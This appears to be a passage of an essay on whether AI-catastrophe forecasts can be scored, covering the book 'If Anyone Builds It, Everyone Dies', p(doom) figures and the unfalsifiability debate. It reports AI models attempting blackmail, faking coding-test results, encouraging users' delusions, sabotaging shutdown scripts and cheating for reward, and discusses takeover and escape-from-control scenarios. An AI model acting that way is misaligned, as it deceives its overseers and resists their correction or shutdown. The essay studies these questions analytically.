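Musk's claim cannot be scored because he wrote of a "risk" and did not say what would count as "seriously dangerous". He was wrong if he meant that a worldwide disaster was certain, but he could claim to have been right if he meant that someone might build something hazardous.

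Five of the seven claims in the table are still open, so they can't yet be counted as failures. The dates of the other two have passed, but neither is a clear failure of a forecast about AI. The table lists well-known statements rather than the results of a systematic search, and someone has no doubt predicted an AI catastrophe for a date that has since passed. A fair count would need a systematic collection like the one Rode and Fischbeck made for climate. On the present evidence, there is little support for the charge that prominent advocates repeatedly set dates for an AI catastrophe and missed them.

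Many of the warnings that critics have in mind were proposals. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for a disaster. Neither did the statement, signed by Hinton and many others that year, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Some organisations proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless, and this may well have damaged their credibility, but proposing a precaution is different from predicting a disaster by a given date.

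A stronger complaint is that the warnings are hard to prove wrong. Bensinger and colleagues report that MIRI's researchers expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The date applies only to building the AI. If nobody builds it by the end of the decade, the claim no longer applies. If somebody does, the claim sets no deadline for the catastrophe, so it could remain unresolved for as long as people survive. The same researchers would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If no such AI exists by about 2045, that will count against their forecast of AI capability, but not their forecast of catastrophe.

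### Forecasts that were too slow

People who accuse AI-safety advocates of crying wolf often add that AI is overhyped, and there is a much fuller record for checking that claim. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they said would take six months took between six and 18.

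Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one such problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. In August 2025 he also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score had reached 94% by September 2026.

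*AI 2027* looks good compared with the other forecasts here. It predicted slightly faster progress overall than occurred, but it underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It projected that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and test scores and revenue are the areas where AI has moved fastest. Most forecasters had expected little change in economic output and employment by now, and he agrees that they were right. His comparison still removes one common reason for dismissing the warnings. Readers who ignored them in 2024 because AI seemed decades away from solving great mathematical problems were relying on a forecast that failed within two years. Test scores cannot settle whether very capable AI would be easy to control, which is a separate forecast that a reader might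 have relied on to ignore the warnings.

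## AI-risk claims with no stated date

Many of the best-known warnings about AI don't give a year. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. People who follow AI also often share their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad, usually without giving a date.

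| Claim | Status in December 2026 | What would change the status |
|---|---|---|
| If anyone builds superintelligence by methods like today's, everyone will die | Pending | Somebody builds it that way, and people either die or survive |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None, because it is not a forecast | Nothing |
| "My p(doom) is 20%" | Unscorable | The speaker says what counts as doom and names a year |

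### The book's conditional claim

The book's title shortens its claim. The full version, which segyges quotes in *Counting arguments and AI*, states without a "probably" that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the claim that one built by methods like today's would kill everyone is still pending. It would fail if somebody built one that way and people went on living. The claim is therefore easier to refute than "AI will kill everyone some day", which would remain open however many harmless superintelligences were built.

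A scorer should settle some of the wording before anyone builds a superintelligence. The claim doesn't say how soon afterward everyone would die. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill us, so ten years seems a fair allowance, although an AI might wait longer. The scorer should also define what counts as "remotely like current techniques." Otherwise, if people survive, a defender could say that the techniques had changed and the claim doesn't apply.

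The word "superintelligence" poses the biggest risk to scoring these claims. deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, complains that nobody has set criteria for when runaway AI has begun, so nobody can ever declare a prediction about it wrong. A forecast that superintelligence will kill people could become just as impossible to fail if people decided that an AI that hadn't killed anyone couldn't have been superintelligent. The scorer can prevent this by defining superintelligence by what it can do, not by how dangerous it turns out to be.

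A forecast's stated confidence also affects how it should be scored. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence would turn out well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answers that the book does not argue for a 10% chance. He is right about the wording. If people survived a superintelligence, the book's claim would be refuted, but someone who had said 10% would receive only a small penalty.

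There is an odd consequence if the authors get their way. According to S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the last chapters of the book call for countries to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment. If countries did this, nobody would ever test the claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares would get no credit for it as forecasters. (They would presumably not mind.)

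### A priority and a percentage

The Center for AI Safety's statement calls for the world to work to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and predicts no event, so fifty years without a catastrophe would not make it wrong, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. But the statement assumes that the risk is big enough to matter, so evidence about the risk can strengthen or weaken the case for its advice.

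A p(doom) figure looks much more like a forecast. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts Yudkowsky's at about 95–100%, Geoffrey Hinton's at 10–20% and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's at 0%. The average among AI researchers in surveys is about 14%, according to the essay. It objects that these figures have no settlement date, and asks what outcome could show that somebody who said 30% was wrong.

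No single outcome could prove a personal probability wrong, but that is true of any probability between 0% and 100%. The essay's conclusion that personal probabilities are inherently unfalsifiable goes too far. If someone said "30% by the end of 2035", a scorer could give them a Brier score in 2036 and compare it with other people's. The essay's stronger point, which applies even to forecasts with a date, is that a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting an event with no precedent.

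Leaving out the date also hides disagreements. Suppose two people both say 20% today, but one thinks the danger is spread evenly over the next 10 years and the other over the next 100. By the formula for the lost letter in the desk, five years without a catastrophe should bring the first person down to 11% and the second only to 19%. Somebody who has given the same undated figure for many years may have been thinking of a century all along, may have seen other news that offset the years without a catastrophe, or may not have reconsidered the figure.

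### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could count against. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI, and they open the essay by remarking that critics say their work will destroy the world.

They want a prediction about the AI we already have, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence. They argue that a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives ought to imply something about today's systems, and they call it functionally unfalsifiable if it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems". They add that the theory would most naturally predict AI plotting to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in its training and rarely if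 ever catch it doing so.

S.K. disputes that last step, arguing that no current AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. Current models can also often detect when researchers are testing them. If this is right, both theories predict few plots today, and the lack of them is hardly evidence for either.

Barnett and colleagues also write that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), or that such capable AI would be so easy to make friendly, yet have always said afterwards that their theory fitted the new facts. The essay suggests that the two men are either reinterpreting old claims or made claims too vague to fail, and that the result is the same either way.

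A scorer can count an earlier claim as failed only if it was specific, because a vague claim was unscorable from the start. Somebody has to find the old text to tell which kind it was, and the essay doesn't quote a specific earlier prediction that turned out wrong.

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI do not appear to have replied to the essay directly. The closest thing to a reply is *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website that the essay quotes. It proposes that AI has "alien drives" that usually happen to line up with being helpful. It argues that ordinary conversations cannot reveal these drives, because companies train AI to be pleasant in them, so the evidence has to come from unusual situations. Its examples include an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trying blackmail, another Claude model faking the results of coding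 tests, and ChatGPT encouraging users' delusions even though it could explain why that was harmful.

This answers the first part of the charge, since it says which evidence should count. But the same page calls language models "noisy sources of evidence" and warns that lessons from them may not carry over to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can't count the blackmail as support and dismiss a clean record as noise. Suppose the alien-drives theory gave an 80% chance that tests would turn up behaviour like this, and the rival theory gave 40%. Finding it would favour alien drives by 2 to 1, and finding nothing would favour the rival by 3 to 1 (60% against 20%). If Yudkowsky and Soares accept the first ratio, they have to accept the second, and it would help if they said in advance what would count as a clean record.

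Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem, because they don't say what an AI would have to do to count as alien. They reply that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism fit a "human drives" theory better because people do all three, but people do a great many things. S.K. offers GPT-4o's fixation on spirals as an example of alien behaviour, and the book's website mentions a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. Barnett and colleagues also set aside the strange behaviour that people can provoke with trick prompts, on the grounds that a superintelligence wouldn't face such prompts. Both sides therefore have reasons to discount results from today's AI that don't support their view.

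### Knowing the end but not the path

Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving out the date mainly by arguing that some things are easier to predict than others. *Book Review*, a post about their book, quotes them as not knowing "whether we have ten years left", but they think that what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence soon can be "an easy call". *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on their website, compares this to the warning about nuclear weapons that the physicist Leo Szilard helped send to the US government in 1939, when he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

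An outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. MIRI's supporters often use the example of people playing chess against a strong program, who can't predict its moves but can predict that they will lose. They can predict this because people have watched such programs win thousands of games, but nobody has observed a superintelligence.

Szilard's case also gives only limited support to people who make undated AI-risk claims. He could not say when a bomb would be built, but he could point to results that other physicists could check. In early 1939, experiments by several groups, including his own, showed that splitting uranium atoms released extra neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. If they hadn't found any, his warning would have been much weaker. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may be unable to say what colour it is, but should be able to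 say where it will appear in the sky next month. We should expect a theory that predicts a disaster to predict at least some of the steps leading to it, though not all of them.

Another reply is that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues, argues that logical arguments are still legitimate in that case. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI could think of it too, even if current models can't. The argument is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it can't also count today's misbehaviour as confirmation.

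None of these replies shows that the claim is likely to be true. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, a response to the essay, accepts the complaint about untestable theories and still takes the risk seriously, but is wary of giving doom a high probability. This position is sensible, because an argument that nobody has been able to test can be a good reason to worry but is a poor basis for being 95% sure.

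### Predictions already on record

Each side has made some claims about the years before superintelligence. They are less precise than a scorer would like.

| Claim | Made by | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 16% chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Yudkowsky | It won in July 2025 |
| A small project's AI in a basement could become able to take over the world within days | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Unscorable because of "could", but the leading AI has come from companies with huge data centres |
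| An AI that understands its own situation will by default look for ways to avoid being shut down | Arbital, an explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material | Disputed |
| While AI is partly able to resist control, people will be able to spot problems and correct them | Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | Pending |

The Olympiad forecast came from a public disagreement with Paul Christiano, who put the chance below 8%. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least 2 to 1. As with the tournament's forecasts of the same event, this is evidence about the speed of AI progress, not its danger.

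The claim about shutdown bears more directly on the danger. Arbital's article listed what the AI would have to understand, including that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, and that people could switch it off. Today's leading models can explain all of this, so the prediction can arguably now be judged. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and a colleague investigated and found that the models seemed confused about their task. When they clearly told the models that allowing the shutdown came first, the sabotage stopped. Palisade's tests, however, found some sabotage even under explicit instructions.

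A supporter could also argue, as S.K. does about takeovers, that a clever AI wouldn't resist until it could win. That may be true, but it is a new claim, and it implies that there would be no visible resistance before then.

Some predictions earn little credit because everyone in the field would have made them. MIRI's supporters sometimes count AI that cheats to get a reward as a successful prediction of MIRI's theory. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues points out that researchers had documented this behaviour before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist got a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

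It is hard to say when the prediction by Barnett and colleagues would count as failed. They point out that language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them. This supports their view for weak AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares never said weak AI was beyond correction. The two sides disagree about AI that is strong enough to resist correction, and there is little evidence yet about what happens in that case.

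### Should people reconsider in 2028?

In June 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post by a LessWrong user called Valentine, suggested that people who worry about AI should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 "feels basically like it does today". Valentine compares the mood to a Shepard tone, a sound that loops but seems to rise forever, because in Valentine's view the fear keeps growing and AGI is always just around the corner.

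Valentine suggests, as part of the explanation, that people with early emotional wounds may be expressing old pain as fear about the world. Valentine admits that this might be wrong and would be hard to disprove, and that anyone who is sure of the case for AI risk could fairly ignore it. More usefully, Valentine asks for ways to make predictions like *AI 2027* "less unfalsifiable". If the scenario doesn't come true, its supporters could say that publishing it changed what happened. Valentine wants people to agree beforehand on how to tell a forecast that changed the outcome from one that was wrong to begin with.

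One commenter replied that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered something like 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. The commenter roughly estimated that a review in 2028 would make no sense for about 80% of registered predictions, and added that most people don't expect anything particularly terrible to have happened by then. Valentine answered that this was new information. Others thought 2032 or 2034 would be a better time for the review, because growth in computing power will probably have slowed by then if AI hasn't already transformed the world.

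Reaching January 2028 without a catastrophe would be a poor test of forecasts that AI will cause one. Even in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, people are still alive then. Someone who thinks the danger lies entirely between 2030 and 2040 gives a quiet 2028 a probability of 100%, so a quiet 2028 is no evidence against their view. January 2028 will be a much better test of the forecasts about AI's abilities, several of which are now due at the end of 2027.

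The trigger is also ambiguous. If "basically like it does today" means that AI has stopped improving, it is already false, since AI can now solve mathematical problems that it could not solve in June 2025. If it means that people are alive and even more alarmed, it will probably be true, but nearly everybody would have predicted that.

Only the person who makes a claim can set its deadline. A scorer may work out what a word like "soon" meant to listeners at the time, but can't do this for a claim with no time word. Valentine calls the proposal a "stop loss order", which is an investor's instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The comparison is good because the order binds the investor, not the company. Anyone may decide to stop donating or worrying in 2028, and writing the date down beforehand helps them be honest with themselves, but it doesn't make someone else's forecast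 for 2035 a failure.

Forecasters who refuse to name any date are harder to prove wrong, but their listeners then have to choose a date for themselves, and the forecasters can't complain much if the listeners choose an early one.

### Reassurance without a date

People who think AI will be fine make undated claims too. "AI will never kill everyone" can only be proven false, while the opposite claim, "AI will kill everyone some day", can only be proven true. Popper's claims about black and white ravens differ in the same way.

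| Undated claim | What would refute it | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will kill everyone some day" | Nothing | Extinction |
| Andreessen's p(doom) of 0% | Extinction | Nothing |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim | People survive a superintelligence built by methods like today's | Everyone dies after somebody builds one |
| "We will fix problems as they arise" | A problem that nobody can ever fix | Nothing |

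Andreessen puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 0%, which means that no evidence could ever change his mind. That is an even stronger position than Yudkowsky's. Cosmos Institute calls the 0% a logical impossibility, which is not quite right, since AI may in fact never kill everyone.

"We will fix problems as they arise" is the hardest of these claims to test, because a fixed problem counts as a success and an unfixed one counts as work in progress. Barnett and colleagues make a better version of the claim because they say when the fixing will happen. They write that there will be a period when AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, during which "we will be able to observe problems, iterate, and course-correct". They would be wrong if an AI escaped control with no warning that people could have acted on. But they don't give a date for the period or say how many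 unfixed problems would be too many. By the standard they apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, their prediction about future AI needs a testable part now. They could supply one by choosing a known fault, such as cheating on coding tests, and saying how rare it will be in the leading models by the end of 2028.

The Metatrends newsletter *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* argues that understanding what people value is itself an ability, so it improves as AI gets smarter. This implies that misbehaviour should become rarer in more capable models, which can be tested. The argument is weaker about motives, because an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, as in ChatGPT's handling of deluded users.

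The newsletter also calls cooperation the "Nash equilibrium of high intelligence". In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on the game, not on the players' intelligence. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual betrayal. When the same players meet repeatedly, both cooperation and betrayal can be equilibria. The claim therefore can't be scored until somebody specifies which game people and AI will be playing.

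A sceptic commenting under the reposted essay by Barnett and colleagues made a much better forecast, putting the chance that a single person or AI agent will have more power than all others combined within the next 10 years below 0.001%. "Power" needs a definition, but the deadline is clear and the estimate is bold. If this doesn't happen, the evidence will favour the commenter over someone who said 10% by only 1.1 to 1, whereas if it does, the evidence will favour the other person by at least 10,000 to 1. The commenter also offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon.

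### Rewriting the book's claim

The conditional claim by Yudkowsky and Soares needs only a few additions before somebody can score it:

> If anyone builds a superintelligence by the end of 2040, there is a 95% chance that fewer than 5,000 people will be alive ten years later.

Under the resolution criteria, an AI would count as a superintelligence if it beat the best human experts on at least 95% of a list of cognitive tasks agreed on by both sides beforehand. The criteria would also require that its makers trained it as a neural network without being able to explain most of its decisions. The 95% is a placeholder for whatever number Yudkowsky and Soares would give, and the limit of 5,000 people comes from the existential-risk tournament.

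If nobody builds such an AI by the end of 2040, the claim is void. If somebody does and people survive the next ten years, the Brier score is 0.90. The last possible date for a verdict is the end of 2050.

The rewording loses a good deal. The book's claim covers a superintelligence built at any time, but the new wording would be void if one built in 2041 killed everyone in 2045. If an AI quietly prepared for eleven years before killing everyone, the reworded claim would already have been judged false. It would also be judged false if an AI took over the world but kept a million people alive. The verdict would still come too late to help anyone decide whether to build a superintelligence, which is the book's subject. An additional prediction about the AI of 2028 would help more with that decision, but it would test only part of the theory.

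Yudkowsky and Soares also did not write the new wording. Unless they agree to it, its failure in 2050 would count as a failed forecast by whoever wrote it.
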